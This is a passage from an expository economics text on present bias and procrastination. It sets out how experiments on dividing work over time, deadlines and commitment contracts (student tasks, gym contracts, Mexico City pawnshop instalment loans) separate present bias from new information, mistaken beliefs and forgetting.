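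The experimenter can choose work that teaches people nothing, such as identical batches of a routine job they have already practised. Prior practice also helps keep the amount of work in the two versions equal, since doing the easy part first might otherwise make the hard part quicker. Something outside the experiment could still make consistent people quit, and more often when more work remains. But at most half of the consistent people who start the version with ten and then fifty hours could quit, whereas every naive person with a β of 0.7 does. The result would be harder to reconcile with time consistency if the same people who quit this version reliably finished the one with twenty and then forty hours.

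### Being better off without an option

A consistent person with correct expectations can't gain from losing an option, because she could always have ignored it. This is still true when she receives news. News makes options more valuable, which is why two extra days lowered the average cost for the woman with the form. Hidden news therefore can't explain why a person does better after losing an option.

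The cost of attention might explain why a time-consistent agent gains from having fewer options, since she has to read, compare and remember them. But removing an option can't save her more than the effort of ignoring it, and in some of the present-bias examples the gain is far larger than that. Kleinberg and Oren's student on the three-week course ends up 2 behind without the deadline and 7 ahead with it. Attention could explain this gain of 9 only if ignoring the option to wait took her as much effort as the whole course.

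To use this test, the observer has to measure whether people are better off, and counting how many finish doesn't measure that. Forcing the owner of the motorbike to complete the repair would get the bike fixed but leave the owner worse off. A request for a deadline isn't proof of a gain either. In a field experiment with students, Bisin and Hyndman (2019, *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*) found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines, but the deadlines did not raise completion rates.

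People without present bias can still gain from losing an option if their beliefs are mistaken. In *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2016) model a person who has to divide a task of uncertain length between two periods. She is happier now if she expects the task to be short. A little optimism makes her plan only slightly worse, so the belief that makes her happiest overall is always somewhat too optimistic, and she does too little work in the first period. Setting herself a deadline lets her keep the pleasant belief and do more of the work on time.

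Experimenters can test the model of Brunnermeier and colleagues against present bias by paying people for accurate predictions of how long a task will take. In the Brunnermeier model, the payment makes people less optimistic, so they spread the work more evenly. In the usual models of present bias, people already judge the task correctly, so the payment wouldn't change how they work.

### Work for a reward that never comes

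If nobody earns the reward, everyone who starts quits, so the share of quitters is above 1 − c/R however large the reward is. Consistent people with correct expectations would therefore never begin Albers and Kraft's scheme, in which Alice washes the car for ten euros she won't collect. They might begin if they benefited from the work in some other way. For example, a woman who trains for a marathon every year and never runs one may be happy just to be fit.

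An employer can also get some consistent people to do more work than the pay is worth by controlling what they know. De Oliveira and Lamba analyse a simple version of a model by Ely and Szydlowski, in which an employee doesn't know whether a task will take one round of effort or two. Suppose each round costs him 10 and the finished task pays 15. He would refuse a task that he knew took two rounds. But if half of all tasks take only one round, he gains 5 on an easy task and loses 5 on a hard one, so he is just willing to start. If he learns after the first round that the task is hard, he still does the second, because it costs 10 and brings 15. Half of all employees therefore do work that costs them 20 for a reward of 15, and de Oliveira and Lamba show that, with these numbers, no other way of informing employees could raise that share. Employees still break even on average, and the employer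 always pays those who finish.

The limit also applies to one person's record if it is long enough. With c at 1 and R at 7, the chance that a time-consistent person with correct expectations quits twenty unrelated projects in a row is under 5 per cent.

### Mistaken beliefs or present bias

Mistaken beliefs about the work can produce almost every pattern that present bias can. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) tried to separate the two by telling people about their past behaviour. Participants divided tasks between the same day and a later one, and could change the division that evening. A week later, the experimenters told some of them how many tasks they had put off and how badly they had predicted their bedtimes. This information should lead someone who had been too optimistic about her free time to plan more realistically. It should not change how someone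 with present bias divides the work, because she already knew how busy she would be, but it might make her want to commit herself in advance.

Among people who had put off work in the first week, those who received the information put off less in the second and were also more willing to commit themselves. Breig and colleagues classed 39 per cent of the people who had changed their plans as mistaken about their time, 25 per cent as present-biased, 21 per cent as both and 15 per cent as neither. These shares are less reliable than the average effects, because the classification compares how much each person changed with how much a single similar person who had received no information changed, and nearly half of people would change more by chance alone.

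The table below assumes that the observer knows the reward's maximum possible value, unfinished work has no value, one person's news is unrelated to another's, and ignoring an option takes no effort. "Mistaken beliefs" are about the work, the reward or the odds, and "naive" includes partially naive.

| Behaviour | Consistent, without news | Consistent, with news | Consistent, with mistaken beliefs | Present-biased |
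|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person starts, then quits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if naive |
| More than 1 − c/R of those who start quit | No | No | Yes | Yes, if naive |
| Quits although nothing was learned | No | No | Only if her beliefs drift by themselves | Yes, if naive |
| Reacts to the order of costs at equal present value | No | Yes, if she may learn something before the last stage | Yes, if she finds out her mistake partway | Yes |
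| Starts several projects before finishing any | No | Yes, if starting reveals which is best | Yes | Yes, if naive |
| Does more work than the reward is worth | No | Yes, in a limited share of cases | Yes | Yes, if naive |
| Is better off without an option | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps working for rewards she never earns | No | No | Yes, while the mistake lasts | Yes, if naive |

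## Whether people change their plans as the date arrives, and why

Records of who started and who quit a task omit too much to distinguish present bias from new information or mistaken beliefs. Experimenters can distinguish them better by asking people in advance how they want to divide a fixed amount of work between two dates, then asking again when the first date comes. Someone with present bias should leave more work for the later date the second time.

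### Dividing the work twice

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, ran this test for seven weeks with students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students did two tedious jobs, copying blurry strings of Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. One task of either kind took a little under a minute.

In the first week, each student divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week she did ten compulsory tasks of each kind and divided the work again without seeing her earlier answers. Each time, she divided the work at five exchange rates, so putting off a task sometimes saved work and sometimes added to it. A random draw then picked one of her twenty answers, and she had to carry it out. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in the seventh week, so the choice of when to work didn't affect how much a student earned or when she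 received it.

Of 102 recruits, 90 finished. A computer error lost one person's answers, and the main analysis leaves out nine others whose answers did not vary with the exchange rate in at least one week. The remaining 80 assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when that date was a week away and 24.1 when it arrived, about 9 per cent fewer.

To turn this drop into a value of β, Augenblick and colleagues assume that a person who does x tasks now and y tasks next week tries to minimise

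(x + 10)^γ + β(y + 10)^γ.

The tens are the compulsory tasks, and γ (gamma), which is above 1, measures how quickly extra tasks become more burdensome. They estimate a daily δ of almost exactly 1, so it drops out. In advance, both weeks are in the future, β applies to both, and at an even exchange rate she plans equal amounts. On the day, she chooses x and y so that

(x + 10)/(y + 10) = β^(1/(γ − 1)).

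Their estimates are 1.59 for γ and 0.89 for β, which make the right-hand side about 0.82. Someone with fifty tasks to divide would plan to do 25 in each week but, when the first week came, would do between 21 and 22 and leave the rest for the second.

The β implied by the same shift depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra tasks become burdensome. If γ were 2, for example, β would be 0.82. The experimenters could estimate γ because they offered five exchange rates, and a person with a high γ divides the tasks fairly evenly at every rate.

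### Work and money

The same students also divided $20 between earlier and later payments, with the earlier one sometimes paid in cash on the spot. For money, Augenblick and colleagues estimate a β of 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which choices they include, and 0.99 is statistically indistinguishable from 1. They classed 56 per cent of people as present-biased over work and 33 per cent as present-biased over money. A person's β for money had almost no correlation with their β for work, so a test with money would not have shown which students would put off work.

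Reddinger's *Temptation* (2025) reports two reviews that pool experiments of this kind. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) covered 28 studies and found no present bias for money. For work, they found an average β between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on how they corrected for bias in the published results. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled twelve studies of real work, which used a wider range of methods, and found an average β of 0.82. One of the twelve was Reddinger's own experiment, part of which gave a far lower β than usual.

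### What people foresee

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 people over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any later date, which gives a β of 0.83. When asked to predict their future choices, they mostly failed to expect this drop. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood at most 24 per cent of their present bias.

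A person with a β of 0.83 who understands 24 per cent of her bias believes that her β is about 0.96. By O'Donoghue and Rabin's reasoning, that gap is easily enough to cause endless delay. If she had to send Akerlof's box, which takes eight hours of work, and lost a quarter of an hour for each day she waited, she would tolerate a delay of six days but expect her later selves to tolerate only one. Each morning she would plan to send the box within two days, and she would never send it.

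People may be even less aware of their own present bias than Augenblick and Rabin's estimate implies. Breig and colleagues point out that participants in that study almost always chose within the range they had predicted, so making a prediction may have led them to stick to it. That would make them look more self-aware than they were. In another experiment, Fedyk asked some people to predict their own choices and others to predict other people's. People showed almost no awareness of their own present bias, yet they expected it in others. Fedyk attributes the difference to overconfidence.

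### Near and distant dates on one occasion

Many earlier experimenters questioned people only once. Reddinger describes an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, who used imaginary money. Offered $50 at once or $55 in four weeks, 82 per cent of people chose the $50. When both dates were 26 weeks further away, only 37 per cent did. This difference resembles the change of mind in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of seven and eight hours of work, but the experimenters did not observe anyone changing their mind. To do that, they would have had to wait 26 weeks and ask the people who preferred the $55 again.

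Let r(t, s) be the weight that a woman, when asked on date t, gives to a payoff on date s relative to the same payoff four weeks after s. Economists distinguish three properties that r may have.

- **Stationarity.** On any one occasion, r is the same for near and distant dates, so it does not depend on s.
- **Time consistency.** For any pair of dates, r is the same whenever she is asked, so it does not depend on t.
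- **Time invariance.** Her attitude to a delay depends only on how far off it is, so r depends only on s − t.

Any two of these imply the third. For example, if r depends only on s − t and does not change with s, it is constant and cannot change with t either. Keren and Roelofsma's result contradicts stationarity. It implies inconsistency only if people's tastes are also time-invariant, and they need not be. A student whose rent is due this week may take the $50 now but choose the $55 for next year. She may keep to that choice when next year comes because no rent is due that week. A person can also treat near and distant dates alike on every occasion and still change her plans if she becomes less patient.

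Augenblick and colleagues made both comparisons with money, and they liken the second to work by the economist Yoram Halevy. In the first, made on a single occasion, people put 54 cents more into the earlier payment when it was immediate than when it was three weeks away. In the second, the experimenters asked about the same two dates again three weeks later, and people put 47 cents more into the earlier payment than they had before. Both differences are small against a budget of $20, and neither is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For choices about work, they made the second comparison, which does not depend on time invariance. But any change of mind still counts as present bias in this comparison, including one caused by new information.

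### Payoffs that may not arrive

Someone who doubts that a promised payment will arrive can look present-biased. Suppose a woman thinks any future payment has a one in ten chance of never arriving, however far off it is. She can have $20 on some future date or $21 a month after that. In advance, she values the two at $18 and $18.90, so she chooses to wait for the $21. When the first date comes, the $20 is certain and the $21 is still worth $18.90 to her, so she takes the $20. An observer would estimate a β of 0.9, but she switched because she now knew that the first payment had come. If payments instead had the same chance of failing in every month of waiting, the risk would act like a lower δ, and she would not switch.

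People also seem to value certainty for its own sake. Keren and Roelofsma repeated their questions with a 50 per cent chance of receiving the chosen prize. The share choosing the earlier $50 fell to 39 per cent when it was immediate and 33 per cent when it was 26 weeks away, so most of the effect of immediacy disappeared. A person who maximised her expected payoff would have answered as before, because halving both chances does not change which option is better. Choices about money that look present-biased may therefore partly reflect a preference for certainty.

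In the experiments with work, people received their pay after all the work was done, so doubts about payment could not favour either date. But only one of each person's many answers counts, which creates another uncertainty. Reddinger tested whether this matters. Online workers divided 360 rows of counting between two consecutive Wednesdays. They chose on the Monday before the first Wednesday and again on that Wednesday, and 180 people completed the study. Some knew in advance which exchange rate would apply. Some learned, before choosing on the Wednesday, whether Monday's or Wednesday's answers would count.

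| What a worker knew when choosing on Wednesday | Chance that her answer counted | Estimated β (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the rate nor the day | 1 in 10 | 0.90 (0.06) |
| Which day's answers counted | 1 in 5 | 0.78 (0.13) |
| Which rate applied | 1 in 2 | 0.34 (0.21) |
| Both | Certain | 0.28 (0.19) |

The first row reproduces the usual result, and the last suggests that the usual method misses most of the present bias. This matters outside the laboratory, where a decision to put off work until tomorrow is normally certain to take effect.

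The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The two lowest estimates rest on two answers per person at a single exchange rate, and they use the γ estimated from the workers in the first row, which was about 1.45. If γ were 1.2 instead, the shift behind the estimate of 0.28 would imply a β of about 0.57. Most of the drop came when workers knew the rate, and Reddinger does not test why knowing the rate mattered more than knowing the day.

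### Tasks seen from a distance

A consistent person may also change her plans because she cannot forecast distant tasks precisely. Breig and colleagues note that Gabaix and Laibson (2017) showed how imperfect forecasts can make people look present-biased, even if the forecasts are right on average.

Suppose a woman knows that a kind of job usually takes 4 units of effort. She has only a vague impression of future jobs, so she sensibly estimates their effort as the midpoint between her impression and 4. She must choose between a job that really takes 10 today and one that really takes 12 next week. Last week they looked like 7 and 8, so she planned to do the first. Today she sees that the first takes 10, while the second still looks like 8, so she puts the work off. She would make the opposite switch with jobs that are easier than usual, doing them sooner than planned, so her errors cancel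 out over all the jobs she meets. But an experimenter who picks unusually tedious work will see only the delays.

Practice should reduce this kind of error. Augenblick and colleagues required their students to do ten tasks of each kind every week before choosing, and used the students' answers at the five exchange rates to estimate how burdensome the tasks felt each week. Present bias remained when the researchers allowed that burden to change from week to week. But practice with the task does not help a student predict how busy the rest of her day will be.

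### Showing people their past choices

Breig and colleagues tested whether plans change because of taste or mistaken beliefs by reminding people of work they had put off. In each of the experiment's two weeks, students divided ten tasks between Monday and Wednesday evening. Each task meant setting 19 sliders to given positions and took about 80 seconds. Students chose a division on Monday morning and again that evening, and a random draw decided which choice counted. The morning choice had a one-in-five chance of counting, or four in five if the student had chosen to commit to it.

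In their model, a student also has other demands on her time, equivalent to a tasks on Monday evening and b on Wednesday. The burden of an evening is the square of everything she has to do in it. On Monday evening, she therefore chooses the number of tasks x that minimises

(x + a)² + β(10 − x + b)²,

which gives

x = [β(10 + b) − a]/(1 + β).

If she expects a and b both to be 5, she plans in the morning to do five tasks each evening. With a β of 0.8, she does only 3.9 on Monday. A student with no present bias also does 3.9 if her other demands that evening turn out to be worth 7.2 tasks instead of the 5 she expected, so observing a single Monday isn't enough to tell the two students apart.

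The two students should respond differently to the reminder. If the second student often underestimates how hard her Mondays will be, she should plan 3.9 tasks for the next one and then do them. The first student should again plan five and do 3.9, unless she binds herself to the plan.

The researchers kept 209 of the 274 students they recruited, and gave 109 of those the reminder at the start of the second week. Among the other 100, students put off about a third of a task more in the second week for each task they had put off in the first. Among students who received the reminder, this link disappeared. For each task they had put off, they also became willing to do 0.44 more extra tasks in exchange for commitment.

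The students also forecast their bedtimes, and on average they went to bed 38 minutes later than planned. The reminder, which mentioned this error, lowered the chance of a student going to bed later than forecast from a predicted 62 per cent by about 13 percentage points. Both explanations predict late nights, but the drop suggests that people can learn to forecast better.

Breig and colleagues conclude that present bias cannot be the only cause of changed plans. They also checked whether students wanted to please the experimenters or appear consistent, but the reminder did not make them more likely to give the same answer morning and evening. Students with present bias might also have mistaken their own weakness for a busy schedule and so planned less work. Those classed as present-biased did not report expecting busier days after the reminder, though this measure was imprecise.

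The evidence is limited in places. Only 15 per cent of the students put off work in the first week, and another 15 per cent brought work forward, so on average the group put off almost nothing. The estimated effect of the reminder puts both kinds of change on a single scale, so it also reflects how students who had brought work forward responded. The division of causes between optimism and present bias covers only the roughly 33 students who had changed their plans and received the reminder.

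The short gap between the two answers may also have hidden some present bias. Reddinger cites a later experiment by Augenblick in which present bias faded within about three days, mostly in the first two. On Monday morning, that evening's work may already have felt partly present, which would leave little room for present bias to change people's answers further by the evening. But people had all day to learn how busy the day was. The design therefore shows that optimism matters, but it is less suited to measuring how much present bias adds.

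### Forgetting

People can also fail to carry out a plan because they forget it. Forgetting alone can delay a task, as Heffetz and colleagues showed with parking tickets, but it is more harmful when people are overconfident in their memory and also have present bias.

Suppose a woman has two weeks to file a form. Filing takes 6 units of effort in either week and brings a later benefit of 20. She believes she has a 95 per cent chance of remembering it next week, but her real chance is 60 per cent.

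- With no present bias, she compares 20 − 6 = 14 for filing now with 0.95 × 14 = 13.3 for waiting, and files now. Her poor memory does no harm.
- With a β of 0.8 and a perfect memory that she can rely on, she compares 16 − 6 = 10 with 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, and waits. Next week she files. Her present bias does little harm.
- With a β of 0.8 and her real memory, she compares 10 with 0.95 × 11.2 = 10.6, and waits. Four times in ten, she then forgets the form and loses the whole benefit.

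If she knew how bad her memory was, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 11.2 = 6.7 to her, and the risk of forgetting would make her file now, as a deadline would. An observer who assumed she remembered the form would conclude that 6 units of effort in the second week felt worse to her than losing the benefit. That would require a β below 0.3, so he would mistake forgetting for very strong present bias.

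Forgetting cannot explain the changed plans in the experiments above, because the people who changed them were logged in and answering the question. Augenblick and colleagues also sent a reminder the night before each session. The experiments may still understate how much forgetting matters in ordinary life, since they mostly leave out people who miss sessions. Breig and colleagues excluded 39 students from their main analysis for missing at least one deadline, although including them barely changed the results.

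### How much each explanation can carry

A small surprise could produce the changes that Augenblick and colleagues attribute to present bias. In their model, a student with fifty tasks and a β of 0.89 moves about three and a half of them to the second week. A consistent student who wants an equal burden in both weeks would do the same if the first date brought unexpected work equivalent to seven tasks, or about six minutes of copying Greek letters. But surprises would explain the overall pattern only if most students were surprised in the same direction and still expected the following week to be clear. Ordinary uncertainty about how hard the work will be does not have this effect. In simulations by Augenblick and colleagues, it generally raised the estimated β, which would hide present bias.

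Running out of time on the day was another possible explanation, but only eight of the 80 divided their tasks with less than two hours left before the midnight deadline. Students who had changed their plans most were more likely to choose a commitment device when it was free, as one would expect of people who foresee their present bias. Optimism about free time does not clearly explain this link.

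In weeks four to six, the second half of the study, the students went through the whole procedure again. The averages for both halves together imply that they did about 0.7 fewer tasks than planned, or 3 per cent, compared with 2.5 tasks and 9 per cent the first time. If a stable taste for the present caused the whole gap between plans and work, the gap should not have shrunk so much. Learning could explain the fall if the first round showed students how little time they would have and they planned more accurately in the second, as the reminded students did in Breig's experiment. Practice had also made the tasks a little quicker, which could explain some of the fall.

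Augenblick and Rabin found that experience also changes plans. People who had just finished some tasks volunteered for less future work than people about to start. Augenblick and Rabin call this projection bias, meaning that people expect to feel later as they feel now. Breig and colleagues reply that people may also have learned that they had been too optimistic about how much they would want to do the work.

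Even if present bias accounts for all the changes in these experiments, the usual estimates of β are too high to explain much quitting. The woman on the evening course joins and then quits only if her β is between 0.5 and about 0.71. With a β of 0.83 or 0.89 she finishes, and with Reddinger's 0.28 she never joins. These are averages, and individual students' estimates in Augenblick and colleagues' study had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so some students may be in the range where she quits. Part of that spread is error, because each person's β is estimated from only twenty answers.

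## Whether people bind themselves, and whether deadlines help

Someone who knows she will change her plans has a reason to restrict her choices beforehand. If the woman on the evening course had foreseen her present bias, she would have accepted a fine for not delivering the project. Economists have long treated asking for such restrictions as the classic sign of foreseen present bias, because a time-consistent person with correct expectations gains nothing from them. A fine for quitting would leave her worse off if she found a good reason to quit, and no better off otherwise. She might accept a free restriction that she expected never to matter, but she wouldn't pay for one.

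The test also avoids the main difficulty with completion dates, because an observer doesn't need to know how much the burden of a task varies from day to day. More variation only gives a consistent person more reason to keep her options open.

### Who asks for an earlier deadline

Naive people see no need for a deadline, so testing whether people choose deadlines does not detect them, even though they do themselves the most harm in O'Donoghue and Rabin's models.

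It can miss sophisticated people too. In Heidhues and Strack's model, where each day's cost is independent of the last, even sophisticated people never want an earlier deadline. The table returns to the form example, with a daily cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and compares a consistent woman with a sophisticated one whose β is 0.8.

| Days allowed | Average cost, consistent | Average cost, sophisticated |
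|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 3.11 |

Present bias makes the sophisticated woman turn down some days she should accept. But each time she waits, she gets a new draw that is on average no worse than the last, so waiting too long does her little harm. Cutting the deadline from three days to two would raise her average cost by 0.7, while her present bias raises it by only 0.06.

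Someone may want a deadline if one busy day tends to follow another and she loses something by delaying. Suppose she must file on Monday or Tuesday, filing on Tuesday loses her an extra 0.4, and the burden of filing is equally likely to be 2 or 8.

- If Tuesday's cost is independent of Monday's, she files on Monday when the cost is 2 and waits when it is 8. She loses 3.7 on average. With a Monday deadline she would lose 5, so she doesn't want one.
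- If Tuesday's cost is always the same as Monday's, she always waits, because 2 today feels worse than 2.4 tomorrow and 8 feels worse than 8.4. She loses 5.4 on average, and a Monday deadline would save her 0.4.

A consistent woman facing the same cost on both days would file on Monday anyway, so the deadline would be worth nothing to her.

Hyndman and Bisin's model has both features, since costs drift and a later reward is worth less. They solved it for 11,880 combinations of parameters, and a sophisticated person chose a binding deadline in about 45 per cent of them. She nearly always chose the earliest possible. That deadline makes her act at once if her cost starts low, but she loses the chance to wait for a high cost to fall. Among those who gained from a deadline, the median gain was 3.5 per cent of the task's expected value.

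The simulation results depend heavily on how long "now" lasts. If the person has thirty days for the task, she sets a deadline in about 95 per cent of cases when "now" lasts only a moment, in under 1 per cent when it lasts ten hours on average, and never when it lasts two days. The simulations also lean towards deadlines, because deadlines became more common as the discount rate rose and the simulations assume high rates. Even the lowest, 2 per cent over the whole period, comes to about 27 per cent a year if the period is a month.

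People without present bias can also want deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin describe a consistent person who knows that the cost of a job tends to rise, but also knows that she will later forget this and wait for it to fall. She may set a deadline to guard against this mistake. Some people with self-control problems, however, never want a deadline. In a theory by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, people suffer from having a tempting option available even when they resist it. Hyndman and Bisin prove that someone of this kind, tempted to put off a task, still prefers the latest deadline. This counts against Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier suggestion that their theory might explain why students ask for deadlines.

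### Binding oneself too weakly

A person who foresees only part of her present bias may choose a commitment that is too weak to work. Suppose a certificate is worth 60 hours of work to her and requires a 50-hour project. With a β of 0.7, the certificate will feel worth only 42 hours when the project falls due, so she will finish only if quitting brings an immediate fine worth more than eight hours.

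- A sophisticated woman arranges such a fine, finishes, and gains eight hours overall.
- A fully naive woman arranges nothing, does the assignment and quits. She loses two hours.
- A partially naive woman with a believed β of 0.8 expects the certificate to feel worth 48 hours, so she thinks a fine of three hours will do. She joins, quits and pays the fine, losing five hours. If nobody had offered her the fine, she would have expected to quit and would not have joined.

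John's *When Commitment Fails* argues that commitment helps fully sophisticated people but may harm partially sophisticated ones. According to Bisin and Hyndman, John's field study also found that partially naive people were more likely to choose weak commitments and later default on them. Taking up a commitment device can therefore be both a sign of present bias and a mistake.

### Deadlines for students

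The best-known deadline experiments are in Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In one, executives on a business course could set their own deadlines for written assignments, and 73 per cent set at least one binding deadline. In another, students proofread texts, and everyone who could set a deadline did so. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people performed worst with no intermediate deadlines, and that those who spaced their deadlines fairly evenly did better.

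Bisin and Hyndman obtained the data and found weaker effects. In the study of written assignments, the groups did not differ significantly on the assignments with deadlines, only in their final grades, which included other work. In the proofreading study, students did better under deadlines but disliked the task more, which leaves some doubt whether the deadlines worked by curbing procrastination. The deadlines were also soft, because students who missed one were penalized for each period of delay but could still hand in the work. A soft deadline is less risky to accept, which may explain why so many people set one.

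In *Field and Online Experiments on Self-Control*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) asked students to study for 75 hours in a monitored room over five weeks. Some had binding weekly targets, such as 15 hours in the first week, but the targets did not increase the number who completed the 75 hours. Hyndman and Bisin suggest this is because a deadline, in their model, helps mainly by getting people to finish at once, which nobody can do with 75 hours of study.

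Bisin and Hyndman designed their own experiment to make the timing of the work easier to interpret. Students at New York University put lists of 150 words (200 in one session) into alphabetical order. A student had two hours to finish a list after opening it, so she couldn't spread the work over several days. If she submitted a list with an error, the program reported the error but not its location. In one part of the experiment, 81 students had a week to sort one list for $20. In the other, 197 students had two weeks to sort three lists for $15 each. Anyone who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list.

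Of the students who could set their own deadlines, 31 per cent did so for the single list. For the first of three lists, between 33 and 62 per cent did, depending on the session. Students set looser deadlines at the end of term, when they were probably busier. This fits the theory, in which unpredictable demands on a person's time make flexibility more valuable. The table shows the share of lists that students completed.

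| | Students set their own deadlines | Evenly spaced deadlines | No intermediate deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 57.1% | Not tried | 45.6% |
| Three lists | 36.8% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The difference for the single list could easily be due to chance. For three lists, students who could set deadlines completed fewer lists than students who had none. This difference is just significant at the 5 per cent level in a test that treats the 384 lists as independent. But students who gave up on one list usually skipped the next, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies. For three lists, the experiment found no benefit from deadlines and only weak evidence of harm.

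Failed attempts help explain why deadlines didn't work. Students put their chance of finishing all three lists at between 83 and 90 per cent, but no more than 38 per cent of any group finished the third. About 62 per cent of those whose first attempt failed never tried again. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92 per cent made no attempt at the second. Students with evenly spaced deadlines tended to start close to each one, which left little time to correct mistakes. Those who started a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing the list, compared with 70 per cent or more for those who started at least a week ahead. Better-organised students probably started earlier, so extra time may not explain the whole gap.

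### Self-control with several lists

Bisin and Hyndman also asked whether present-biased students put off the work. They had no direct measure of β, so they used survey answers to predict which students would set a deadline, and classed those with a predicted chance above one half, about 42 per cent, as present-biased. With one list, these students finished later than the others, although about as many had finished by the end. With three lists, they finished just as early as the others. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves, perhaps by making them plan their time. On this reading, the students who set deadlines for three lists underestimated their own self-control.

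The argument is partly circular, because it treats wanting a deadline as a sign of present bias. Students who set deadlines described themselves as less conscientious and more impatient, but they also had more assignments due and spent more time socialising. Some of those classed as present-biased may instead have been busy, and busy students could finish a single list late without any present bias. If the label is unreliable, the lack of a difference with three lists is weak evidence about self-control.

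In an earlier version of the paper, from 2018, Bisin and Hyndman estimated β directly from students' deadlines and completion dates. For students with present bias, they found a β of about 0.23 with one list and no present bias with three. When they used the dates students attempted a list instead of the dates they completed it, the one-list estimate rose to 0.62. About half of the apparent present bias was therefore due to something else, such as students not expecting to make mistakes. The 0.23 estimate is also far below most estimates from experiments with real work.

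### Contracts for more visits and for fewer

Commitment contracts can change what people do. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account where they could deposit money, which they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers who received the offer were more likely to pass a surprise test a year after the start. But a penalty can change people's behaviour whatever their reason for accepting it, so we can't tell from this result why the smokers signed up.

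Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested those reasons with 1,248 members of a gym. They offered people a choice between a payment with no conditions and the same payment only if they visited the gym often enough. Accepting the condition can only lose a person money, so the classic reading is that she wants to make herself exercise. The researchers also offered a payment that depended on visiting the gym less often, which hardly anyone who needs help to exercise more should want. Yet about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer.

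Some people must have accepted contracts for reasons other than self-control. They may have misread the question, answered almost at random because they didn't much care, or agreed because they thought the researchers wanted them to (a demand effect). How to interpret the other acceptances depends on which of these reasons applied.

- If the people without a real wish for commitment accept every offer, they make up half of those who took the contract for more visits. The other half may want it for the classic reason.
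- If they accept four offers in five at random, they make up five eighths.
- If they accept half of all offers at random, they would account for every acceptance.

The overlap of one half is therefore the smallest share of acceptances that need another explanation, as long as nobody sincerely wants both contracts.

Other results support the same conclusion. The contracts increased exercise, but people who accepted them were hardly more likely than others to be time-inconsistent, or to think that they were. When Carrera and colleagues gave some members information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. If people had signed because they understood their weakness, understanding it better should normally have raised demand. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left members worse off on balance, and that a small subsidy for each visit,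 which doesn't penalize people who fall ill, could have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

Evidence on who wants commitment is mixed. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment, the students who postponed the most work were more likely to choose commitment. But *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sadoff and colleagues in which the most time-inconsistent people were the least likely to want it. Naivety could explain the second result.

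### Instalments required and instalments offered

An experimenter can get round the difficulty of interpreting people's requests for a restriction by also imposing it on people who would not have chosen it. DiTraglia and colleagues did this with about 4,500 customers of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City, who leave valuables, usually gold, as security for a small loan. A typical loan is 70 per cent of the value of the gold, at 7 per cent interest a month for three months. Borrowers can repay at any time in that period, but if they don't repay in full they lose the gold and any money they have already paid. On average they put their chance of getting the gold back at 92 per cent, yet 44 per cent of loans ended in default.

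The researchers divided borrowers into three groups. One group got the usual flexible loan. Another had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a late fee of 2 per cent of the instalment. The lender collected this fee only from people who eventually repaid the loan. The third could choose between the two contracts, and only 11 per cent chose instalments.

Required instalments reduced the default rate by 7.7 percentage points, or about a sixth, and the cost of borrowing by 19 per cent. To estimate the effect on people who would not have chosen instalments, the researchers compared the group that had to use them with the group that could choose. Both groups contained the same kinds of people, and the 11 per cent who wanted instalments had them in either case. If being able to choose has no effect of its own, any difference in average cost came from the other 89 per cent, and dividing it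 by 0.89 gives the average effect on them. They saved an average of 192 pesos, or 6.8 per cent of the loan.

DiTraglia and colleagues found no sign that people who chose instalments saved more than those who didn't. That finding is less secure because only 11 per cent chose them. To estimate the effect on this group, the researchers have to divide by 0.11, which magnifies any chance difference between the groups about ninefold.

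A consistent borrower with correct expectations could have paid monthly under the flexible contract, so the restriction should not have saved her anything. She might accept higher costs for flexibility, for instance because she valued cash very highly in the first months. But the researchers calculate that only a discount rate of over 1,000 per cent would justify that preference, and allowing for travel costs and the personal value of the gold didn't change the result. The savings therefore suggest present bias, mistaken beliefs or both, although lower borrowing costs don't prove that every borrower was better off overall.

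Measures of present bias from a survey before the experiment did not predict which borrowers chose instalments, and neither did measures of overconfidence. But the effect on people who would have refused instalments varied in strength with how certain they had been of recovering their gold. DiTraglia and colleagues think overconfident borrowers probably turned instalments down because they believed they were in no danger of defaulting. They don't claim to have settled the question, and they acknowledge that their measure of present bias has limits. The two explanations also overlap. A naive borrower who expects to save for her repayments but spends the money each week is overconfident about getting her gold back because she fails to foresee her present bias.

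DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their results with *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott and colleagues, 2022), a study of American payday borrowers. Those borrowers predicted their future borrowing to within four percentage points and wanted an incentive to avoid it, but the incentive helped them less than they expected. In Mexico City, most borrowers didn't want a restriction that would have saved them money. The share of people who accept a commitment is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share with present bias, since naive people refuse commitments that would help them and others accept for unrelated reasons. Turning down the opposite contract and paying for the restriction is good evidence that someone distrusts her later choices. She may expect to be present-biased or to misjudge the work, and we can't tell which from her request for a deadline.

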